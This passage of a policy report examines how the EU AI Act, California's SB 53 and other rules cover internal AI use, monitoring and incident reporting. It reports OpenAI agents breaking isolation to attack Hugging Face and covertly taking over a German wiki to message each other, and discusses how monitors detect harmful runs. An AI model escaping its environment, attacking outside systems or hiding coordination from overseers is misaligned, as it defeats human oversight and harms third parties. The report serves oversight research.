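The Hugging Face agents were under evaluation, so the exemption for testing would seem to apply. But if OpenAI's staff already used the same research model for other work, the company had arguably put it into service, and the exemption would have ended. Andrš argues that a developer cannot assume an unreleased model is outside the Act. It is also unclear whether use outside the Union counts, since the definition of putting into service refers to use "in the Union". But the Act also covers systems abroad whose output is used in the Union, which might include an agent in California that sends its results to researchers in Paris.

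The rules are clearer for a model that the developer eventually releases. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks signatories to assess risks throughout the model's life, including development, and to describe how they have used the model, for instance to build or evaluate other models. Signatories may still provide this information only after the internal use has happened.

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, only days after the attack (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that they covered model security, outside evaluations, and monitoring of models on the market. The security questions could reveal something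 about conditions inside a company, but the monitoring questions would not cover a model that is never released.

### California's reports and what other American laws add

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, meaning those above both the compute and revenue thresholds, to explain in their published safety frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the office in writing.

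The duty applies even without a release, but the company decides how to make the assessment. The law does not require it to count its agents, describe their permissions or run any particular test. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed causes, but a break-in at one company would normally do far less damage, so a developer could honestly report a low risk of catastrophe a month before one.

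The law's main public report on a new model, by contrast, is due when the developer makes the model available to third parties, so people outside the state government learn little about a model that stays in the company. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and expects California to need a further response if AI systems begin to fully automate AI research.

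New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's framework but also requires developers to register. Officials will therefore know which companies should be sending them reports, which helps with the "null compliance" seen under an earlier New York policy, but they still won't know which unreleased models those companies are using.

The federal bills would give regulators another way to cover the same developers. The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act both use a training-compute threshold, so they could cover a company before it releases anything, though the Great American AI Act would exclude companies below its minimum revenue.

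Broadband Breakfast reports that a separate bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state law on frontier model safety and catastrophic risk. It could end California's internal-use reports unless Congress replaced them. Other lawmakers have proposed a "kill switch" that would let a developer suspend a model that poses a severe risk. But the developer has to notice the danger first, and OpenAI took a week to connect its agents with the July attack.

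Much of the federal discussion still concerns release. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) list mandatory testing before deployment and support for independent evaluations among the ideas under discussion. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the White House had still not published its testing framework in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

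### Dates, permissions and monitored runs

A regulator could ask a developer when staff first used a model and when the company released it. The time between the two dates shows how long the company had a capability that outsiders could not examine. Companies would need a common definition of first use, since one might count the first test and another the day all staff gained access. An inspector with access to computer logs and employees could detect a false date.

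The time between a model's first use inside the company and its release is a poor measure of harm by itself. A developer might spend six months testing a model carefully or six months using it to rewrite its security software. If a law penalised long intervals, companies could release a limited version early or cut their testing short. Some proposals would instead require three to nine months of public use before a developer could use a model for internal research. Lorica doubts that this would help, because the public would not give the model access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems.

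The number of agents is hard to define, because one agent can start others and a company can run several copies under one name. Their permissions are a better measure of the danger. Ten agents that can change training code may pose a greater risk than 1,000 that can only read documents. A company could report how many agents can reach the internet, alter the company's code, copy a model's parameters or change the tools that monitor them. An inspector could check this list against the access settings. But the July agents were supposed to be isolated, so an accurate list of intended permissions would have shown no internet access. The inspector would also have to test whether the isolation works.

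The share of runs that the company monitors is easy to express as a percentage, but it is useful only alongside the monitor's success rate:

share of harmful runs detected = share of runs monitored × share of harmful runs the monitor recognises

Suppose one company monitors 95% of its runs with software that detects 60% of harmful behaviour, and another monitors 80% with software that detects 90%. If unmonitored runs are as likely to be harmful as monitored ones, the first company will detect 57% of its harmful runs and the second will detect 72%. A rule based only on coverage would wrongly rank the first company higher. It would also encourage companies to monitor more runs with cheaper, weaker software.

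Outsiders can measure how well a company's internal monitor works by planting harmful behaviour and checking whether the monitor finds it. METR published a test of this kind on Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026. Such tests should include groups of agents, because software that checks each run separately may miss a plan that many agents make together.

### How much of the research AI does

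Developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones, so dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than regulators expect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026, found that this evidence depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

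Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The index rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic chose the definition and the categories, and used its own models to make the ratings. No outsider has published a check of the result.

The increase is large enough that something has probably changed, but the level is hard to interpret because an index of this kind depends heavily on the unit. Suppose AI leads 26 of 100 tasks, each of which would take a person two hours, while people lead the other 74, which take 20 hours each. AI then leads 26% of the tasks but only 3.4% of the hours. Another company could count hours and report a much lower figure for the same work. OpenAI has set itself different milestones, an automated "research intern" and later an automated researcher,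 so a regulator could not rank the two companies even if both were completely honest.

The share of research work that AI does is not a direct measure of how much it speeds up the research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The speedup could be larger if AI also helped with the work that people lead, or smaller if staff spent much of their time correcting AI's work.

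From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was also very uncertain.

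The assessment relied partly on models that the public had never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three whose training Anthropic completed between July and October. Including unreleased models raised the benchmark-based estimate of the acceleration to 1.9 times, compared with the 1.7 Anthropic had published with an earlier model. A regulator that looked only at released models would have underestimated the acceleration.

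Estimates of how much AI raises productivity inside the company differ widely. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Controlled trials would normally help settle the dispute, but METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that its trials had become unreliable because some developers refused to take part or left out work that they did not want to do without AI.

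The public cannot check most of METR's evidence, because Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information on most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say that it depended on the missing material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. This is better than a company's word alone, but readers must still trust METR's judgement. Critics quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) point to that lack of rigour, and to spending on computing that has grown even faster than the models' abilities, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

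Small differences in a reported speed-up can matter when a company's own rules depend on them. Anthropic told investors, in a filing for its planned share offering, that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to a consultant's account, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two in its public report in August, but said in the private version that it was plausible the company had exceeded that factor. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference.

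### The case against rules for internal use

Companies have a good reason to keep some of this information secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Publishing them could therefore increase the danger METR was assessing.

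The objection that disclosure would help competitors is strongest against publishing training methods. It is much weaker against confidential reports to an agency, and weaker still against reporting figures such as the share of runs monitored, which would tell a competitor little about how to train a better model. Confidential reporting would leave the public less able to check the regulator, but a legislature could reduce this problem by requiring the agency to publish totals and state which information it had withheld.

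Another objection is that rules would slow useful research. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, raises it in *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. He fears that policy will penalise the ordinary use of AI to improve AI, a long-standing research practice, and hold back fields such as biomedicine. He objects mainly to how much a rule would cover, but he supports laws that would stop companies from letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight.

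The scope of a ban on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems, would depend on how lawmakers define the term. Lorica asks whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lawmakers can avoid much of this difficulty by regulating what a model has access to. A rule might require a company to evaluate a model before letting it change training code, whether or not anyone calls the work self-improvement. Someone would still have to set the pass mark, and Lorica doubts that a laboratory's own assessment would be enough.

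METR's experience supports that doubt. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered Anthropic's staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample and its framing, and because people find such effects hard to estimate. An outside reviewer with access can find such faults, which is one argument for placing evaluators inside companies.

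Lorica finds rules on security easier to defend than restrictions on research. He would require developers to monitor for unauthorised activity by agents, reassess their security controls regularly and report serious incidents involving internal models, though lawmakers would first have to define an incident. He also accepts short delays to complete safety tests. Researchers need realistic environments to find out whether a model can hack, but they can build these without giving the model unrestricted access to other people's systems. If every internal evaluation required heavy paperwork, a developer might run fewer of them and know less about its models. A requirement to prove that the test environment is isolated would take about the same work whether the developer ran ten evaluations in it or a thousand.

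## Monitoring and incidents after release

A regulator who counts any people harmed while using a released model measures harm directly, instead of a proxy such as training compute or a test score. Almost every government can act after release. Few countries have companies that train the largest models, and Ansari argues that much of the world has real leverage over AI only where people use it.

The evidence of harm is scattered, however. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller he can safely take, gets a wrong answer and ends up in hospital. The company that runs the chatbot has the conversation but doesn't know that he fell ill, and the hospital may never hear about the chatbot. If he used an app that another company built on the model, the model's developer may not know about either the conversation or the illness.

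Products also change while officials are measuring them. A company might connect its assistant to customers' email in March and to their bank accounts in June. Even if errors per 1,000 requests halved by June, customers could be worse off, because a mistaken payment does more harm than a badly worded email. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, nobody keeps shared records.

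### What a provider can record

The largest providers (companies that run models for customers) already count the tokens that go into and come out of the model for each request, including those it uses for reasoning. They charge by these counts, so customers have a reason to look for errors. A regulator could use the counts to see how heavily people use a model, but they don't show whether it is writing a cookery book or malware.

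Providers can also count refusals and blocked answers, but they block answers in different ways. Ansari found that Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, while OpenAI offers a free checking tool that customers' software must call separately. Google lets customers choose how strictly to block each of four categories of harm, and Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers. If one provider blocks 0.2% of requests and another 0.5%, the second may have more malicious customers, stricter filters or customers who chose stricter settings.

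Counts of abuse reports and suspended accounts have a similar weakness, since 1,000 suspensions could mean 1,000 offenders or 50 who keep opening new accounts. Providers can trace each request to an account, and some check identity documents in certain cases. But an account may belong to a start-up that serves 10,000 people, and only the start-up knows who they are.

According to documentation that Ansari collected in May 2026, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google kept its for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. An investigator who learned of a crime after six weeks might find the evidence at Google but not at OpenAI. Some OpenAI customers can arrange for the company to keep none of their data. That protects confidential work, but it leaves an inspector with nothing to check the provider's account against.

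Ansari considers monitoring individual requests closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and finds it unsettled whether privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR allow as much monitoring as enforcement would need. A regulator could instead ask for totals, such as the number of accounts suspended for attempted fraud, but an independent reviewer would still have to read a sample of the conversations to catch a false total.

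### Twenty ways to govern a running model

In September 2026, Ansari classified 20 mechanisms for governing models while they run. Six monitor use, for example by counting tokens or tracing requests to accounts. Seven help verify what happened, for example with digital signatures that reveal changes to the record of an agent's actions. The other seven limit what people or models can do, by filtering answers, capping the number of requests or suspending a customer.

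Ansari found that 15 of the 20 had a commercial basis, meaning that a major provider already used the underlying technology in its products. A regulator could not necessarily rely on all 15. The 15 include reports of capability evaluations, in which providers describe their own results without offering technical proof that they ran the tests. Of the other five, he expects two to be ready in two or three years and two to need longer research. The last, measuring the electricity each request uses, is still speculative as a governance tool.

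He then rated how well each mechanism would work against different opponents. The table shows how many of the 20 mechanisms he rated adequate against a customer who misuses a model and against an uncooperative operator (the organisation that runs the model).

| Opponent | Few resources | Moderate resources | Resources of a state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Operator | 9 | 2 | 0 |

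Seventeen of the 20 mechanisms were inadequate against a state operator, and the other three offered partial protection. Most fail because they depend on the operator's honesty. A government that runs a model on its own computers can switch off the filters and report whatever it likes. Anyone who can change a model's parameters can also retrain it not to refuse. Controls outside the model, such as a separate filter, can still work after retraining if somebody else operates them.

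These ratings are Ansari's judgement alone. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreeing with Ansari on five and differing by one step on a four-step scale on the other two. This gave a kappa of 0.74, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That version of kappa treats near misses leniently, and the stricter version gives 0.53. With only seven items, a single changed rating would move either figure considerably. The second person did not check the ratings against opponents, so the zero in the table has less support than the 15.

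### What counts as a serious incident

Lawmakers mostly rely on incident reports to learn about harm. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
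- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.

The definition suits a finished product better than a general-purpose model. If a tumour detector misses a cancer, the hospital knows which product it used and what happened to the patient. A general-purpose model may be one component of thousands of products, and it can contribute to harm while working as designed. If a fraudster uses a model to write convincing letters, the developer may never hear of the victims' losses. If it does, it must decide whether the model "indirectly" led to them.

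The law firm DLA Piper (2025) observes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. The Commission published draft guidance on them in September 2025, but according to Freshfields, another law firm, it covers only high-risk systems and not the duty on models. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for assuming that one system fails once and causes one harm. Several agents might each make a small error that does little damage alone, but together the errors might shut down a port.

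The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific about models. It sets reporting deadlines by type of event, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists. It also asks for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California's SB 53 sets deadlines for "critical safety incidents". Under both, the reporting period starts only when the developer learns of the incident.

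| Rule | Event | First report due within |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
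| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |

California's reporting deadlines apply to fewer events than the EU code's. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. If someone stole a frontier model's parameters and nobody was hurt, a developer that has signed the EU code would have five days to report it, but California would not require a report under the category for theft.

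The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the attack on Hugging Face met all these conditions. They object that the duty to report depends on whether deception or a higher risk was involved, which officials usually need a report to find out. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the EU's Act made the same attack reportable but may not cover future ones.

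### The agents on the German wiki

These definitions are hardest to apply to an incident with no clear victim. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers and used it to pass messages to each other. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and reconstructed the deleted pages from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

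OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and has filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when OpenAI sent it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has shown measurable harm or theft, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied. Article 55 also applies only to models on the European market, and it's unclear whether the agents' models were. Companies acting in good faith could therefore have disagreed about whether to report the incident.

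Such an event can also come to light outside the developer's own monitoring. Signatories of the code must watch news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The AI Office has added its own channels. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous one for insiders and another for companies that build on someone else's model. The public complaints tool covers AI systems but not breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, so an ordinary user who suspected such a breach would need another way to report it.

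Once the Commission suspects an omission, it can demand documents from the developer and fine the developer for incorrect or misleading answers, Mondaq reports. This makes it risky to lie about a known incident, but it doesn't help with incidents nobody has noticed.

### Why a rising count may be good news

The number of incident reports depends on how many incidents occur, how many of them anyone notices, and how many of those companies report. Suppose 200 incidents occur in one year and companies report 10% of them. The next year 150 occur, but companies have better monitoring and report 40%. The official count triples, from 20 to 60, although incidents have fallen by a quarter.

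Incident counts can also rise because more people use a product. If a product's users grew from 50 million in the first year to 200 million in the second, and incidents rose from 20 to 60, the rate would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 per million users. Regulators would need usage figures in a common unit to calculate this rate, and nobody has those figures for downloaded models.

It can be unclear how many incidents a set of reports covers. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a European bank that uses AI to score borrowers, where one incident can trigger four reporting regimes, each with its own authority, form and deadline. The EU's code of practice, meanwhile, lets a developer group several similar incidents into one report. Counting reports could therefore overstate or understate the number of incidents.

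Two independent sources of reports can help to estimate how many incidents nobody reported. Suppose a company's monitoring finds 40 incidents, outside researchers find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The company found 12 of the researchers' 30, or 40%, which suggests that its 40 are also about 40% of the total:

total incidents ≈ (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 would remain unknown. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. But both groups tend to find conspicuous incidents, so the true total would probably be higher.

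Penalising companies for a high count would make matters worse, because the easiest way to report fewer incidents is to stop looking for them. This is another case of Goodhart's law. Voluntary reporting has a milder version of the same problem because, as Arnold and Llerena observe, companies that disclose more attract more scrutiny.

### Events too rare to count

Counting incidents works reasonably well for common harms. If a product causes about 100 injuries a month, chance alone will usually keep the figure between 80 and 120, so a rise to 200 would stand out. Counts are less useful for catastrophes that kill thousands of people, because one may never have happened and regulators cannot wait for several before they act.

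A period without catastrophes is some evidence that they are rare, but weak evidence. Suppose a catastrophe happens at a constant average rate of λ per system-year, a system-year being one AI system in operation for one year. The chance of seeing none in n system-years is:

P(no events) = e<sup>−λn</sup>

The 95% upper bound is the highest rate λ that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no events in n system-years. Setting that chance, e^(−λn), equal to 0.05 gives λ = ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. A regulator therefore needs about 3,000 system-years without a catastrophe to show that the rate is below one per 1,000 system-years. If one catastrophe occurred, the regulator would need about 4,700 system-years in total, and people would already have suffered the event the rule was meant to prevent.

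Running 3,000 copies of a model for one year provides less evidence than 3,000 independent system-years would, because the copies share the same weaknesses. One unusual situation could make all of them fail together, and a year without that situation would reveal little. Developers also replace their models every few months, and experience with an old model only partly applies to the new one.

One catastrophe per 1,000 system-years is a poor target if many systems are in use. With 3,000 systems, it would mean about three catastrophes a year. If society instead wants fewer than one per 1,000 years from all systems together, it would take 3,000 calendar years without a catastrophe to show that it had reached this target. Running more systems would not shorten that time, because each one adds risk as well as evidence.

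An increase in risk would be almost as hard to notice. With 100 systems and a true rate of one catastrophe per 1,000 system-years, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is about 90%. If the rate doubled, that chance would still be about 82%.

### What makes a near miss informative

Safety regulators in other industries study near misses, events that could have led to an accident but did not. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations that people report within ten days. Near misses are far more common than crashes, and the people involved are alive to explain what happened.

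A near miss is informative when it follows the same path as the accident for at least part of the way. Regulators can then divide the accident into steps and estimate each one:

accidents per year = near misses per year × chance that the remaining safeguards fail

Suppose agents across the industry escape from their test environments 30 times a year, and the next safeguard fails to stop them one time in ten. About three escapes a year would reach an outside company's systems. A few years of records would be enough to estimate both the escape rate and the safeguard's failure rate. If one such intrusion in 1,000 became a catastrophe, the rate would be 0.003 a year, or about one every 330 years. But nobody has data for that last step, and if the true figure is one in 100, a catastrophe is ten times as likely. Near misses therefore give better estimates of the early steps, where companies can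 intervene, than of the final risk.

The calculation also goes wrong if one flaw defeats several safeguards. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but up to 10% of the time if they share a weakness. A useful incident report would therefore state which safeguards failed and which one finally worked, if any, as well as how long the event lasted and who noticed it. On the German wiki, the number of posts is less worrying than the fact that the agents kept posting for two months and were discovered by outsiders.

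Arnold and Llerena find that existing state laws require incident reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary. They would base the duty to report on what officials could learn from an event, whether or not anyone was hurt. Such events include a model showing an unexpected ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure. To limit the burden, they would let companies send many of these reports periodically and in some cases combine and anonymise them.

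A reporting rule would need a threshold, because filters stop many requests every day and reporting each one as a near miss would make the important cases hard to find. Regulators could require a report only when an event gets past a safeguard that the company's safety case depends on. Companies would then have to name those safeguards in advance, and inspectors could test whether they work.

On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The reports may help other developers recognise similar behaviour. But OpenAI chose which events to publish, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how often its models misbehave, and a competitor that published none would not necessarily have safer models.

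## Rules on how companies manage risk

Regulators cannot be sure from training compute, test scores or incident counts how much harm a model will do. Most current AI law therefore relies on management-based rules, which regulate companies' procedures for dealing with risk.

### The argument for leashes

Coglianese and Crum would rather make companies keep AI on a leash than put up the "guardrails" politicians often call for. A guardrail, they argue, suits a road whose course engineers already know, and it needs no further attention once it is in place. A dog on a leash can explore, but somebody has to hold the other end. For an AI company, this means writing down what a system is for, working out how it could fail and whom that would hurt, taking precautions, checking whether they work, and revising them. Quality managers in factories call this cycle "plan-do-check-act".

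AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for most fixed rules, and even well-meant ones can fail. If a legislature forbids developers to use race as an input to their models, a model that ranks loan applicants can still learn to discriminate by race using their postcodes. The ban may also stop the developer from finding out, because a test for racial bias needs data on race. A management-based rule would require the developer to look for discrimination and reduce it, whatever its source.

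Coglianese and Crum also discuss a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else, and the human supervisor was distracted. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. A regulator could hardly have written a rule for that failure in advance, but the reviewer would also have had to think of night testing without the benefit of hindsight.

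They accept fixed rules where the problem is clearly defined and the remedy is obvious, as with the crisis hotline message and the test for car brakes. Even then, they would keep the general duty to look for other risks, because a chatbot that always gives the hotline number might still encourage an eating disorder.

A regulator can also impose stricter requirements on a particular company. For example, if a company's earlier models leaked personal information, the regulator could require more frequent monitoring or make the company get its risk plan approved. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower risks after similar rules on toxic pollution and food safety, but they stress that such results are not guaranteed.

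### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires a company to first remove or reduce risks through design, then add controls for those it cannot remove, and finally inform and train users. The company must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it chose beforehand. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act gives no figure for this, so the company decides what qualifies.

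Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for doing all this consistently. BSI, Britain's standards body, lists the subjects the system covers, including design, data, testing, monitoring after sale, and product changes.

For software that ranks job applicants, for example, an inspector can check whether the company set its error threshold before it ran the test, whether the version on sale is the one it tested, and whether anyone dealt with later complaints. The company must keep its documentation for ten years. Authorities can also demand the training data and, if the documents and tests leave doubts, the source code.

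An inspector can check whether staff follow the procedures by reading a sample of records. If staff skipped a required review on one in ten updates, a random sample of 20 updates would include at least one lapse about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). If they skipped it on one in 100, that chance would fall to about 18%.

It is much harder to judge whether the procedures are good enough. If the software wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants, the inspector can confirm the figure but has no legal limit to compare it with. For most high-risk uses, the company assesses its own compliance before sale. Outside assessors mainly check biometric systems and products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

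### The EU code's safety and security chapter

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of models with systemic risk, and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. A developer that signs the code writes a framework for managing risk and sends it to the AI Office, then sends a report on each new model.

The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. The developer explains which tiers it considers acceptable, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the model passes the developer's own test.

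Two developers can both comply with the code while accepting very different risks. One might treat a model as unacceptable if it doubles a novice's chance of completing the laboratory steps for making a virus, while the other sets its limit at a tenfold increase. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 6.6% of the novices without AI completed the steps. At that baseline, the first developer's limit would be a completion rate of about 13%, and the second's would be 66%. The AI Office can ask both for their reasons, but the code sets no numerical limit of its own.

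The code is more specific about who must manage risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. In a large company, these might go to a board committee, the managers who run the projects, a risk officer and the internal auditors. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. An official can check names, budgets and computing allocations against the company's records.

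Under the code, companies should also have a "healthy risk culture", which is much harder to inspect. A staff survey could help, but employees who are afraid to raise concerns with their managers may also be afraid to say so in a survey.

Signing the code is a recognised way for a developer to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models. Unlike following a harmonised standard, signing does not give the developer an automatic presumption of compliance. A developer that does not sign has to convince the AI Office by other means.

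### California's duty to publish a framework and follow it

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and who in the company ensures that all this is done. The company must review the framework every year and publish any significant change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

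The company must also follow the commitments it publishes. Because these are public, journalists, rival companies and former employees can notice when the company breaks one, as can the state's Attorney General. The company may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, which matters because outsiders can seldom see whether a promised test took place.

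But the law gives companies a reason to promise little. A breach is much easier to prove if a developer has committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in training compute than if it has committed to testing them "as appropriate". The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the law's $500 million limit, so reputation probably matters more than the fine.

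| | EU rules for high-risk systems | EU code for models with systemic risk | California SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | The company | The company, with reasons for each tier | The company |
| What an inspector can check most easily | Records, test dates, versions | Tiers, test results, assigned responsibilities | Conduct against published promises |
| What the public can read | A short entry in a database for many uses | Summaries in some cases | The framework, with redactions |
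| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, if higher | The same, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |
| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 |

### A certificate and a promise

Companies can also voluntarily adopt a management system such as the one described in ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for organisations that develop or use AI. A company can pay an outside body to certify that it meets the standard. The certificate covers the company's management processes and does not show that a particular model is safe.

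The European Commission decided that the standard could not satisfy Article 17 because its objective and concept of risk differ from the AI Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If a bank's model wrongly rejects creditworthy customers, the bank might consider the lost interest a small business risk, but a family that cannot buy a house as a result has suffered a serious harm.

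The White House accord of September 2026 also focuses on management. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditor could check that the committee exists and meets, but the accord is voluntary.

### Europe's late standards

On 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for it, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in the adoption*. The request covered risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and the assessment of compliance. A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the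 standards.

According to a timeline from the Council of the European Union, the standards were due in April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and a second request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were to start. Even if CEN and CENELEC had met that deadline, companies would have had almost no time to adapt.

In February 2025, a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one should cover. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. If the public consultation on a draft goes well, they publish it without a formal vote. They deal with any comments in the next version, so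 until then a company may have to follow a standard with known faults.

Late in 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties by linking their start to the availability of standards, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, instead sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the delay should leave time to put the standards in place.

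Three days after that law took effect, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard, on quality management. The EU cited the standard in the Official Journal in October. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a company that follows it is now presumed to comply with Article 17. According to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026*, the standard includes a mapping for companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001.

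An undated list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on standards and quality, shows the situation after that standard was finished. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Document | Latest known state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
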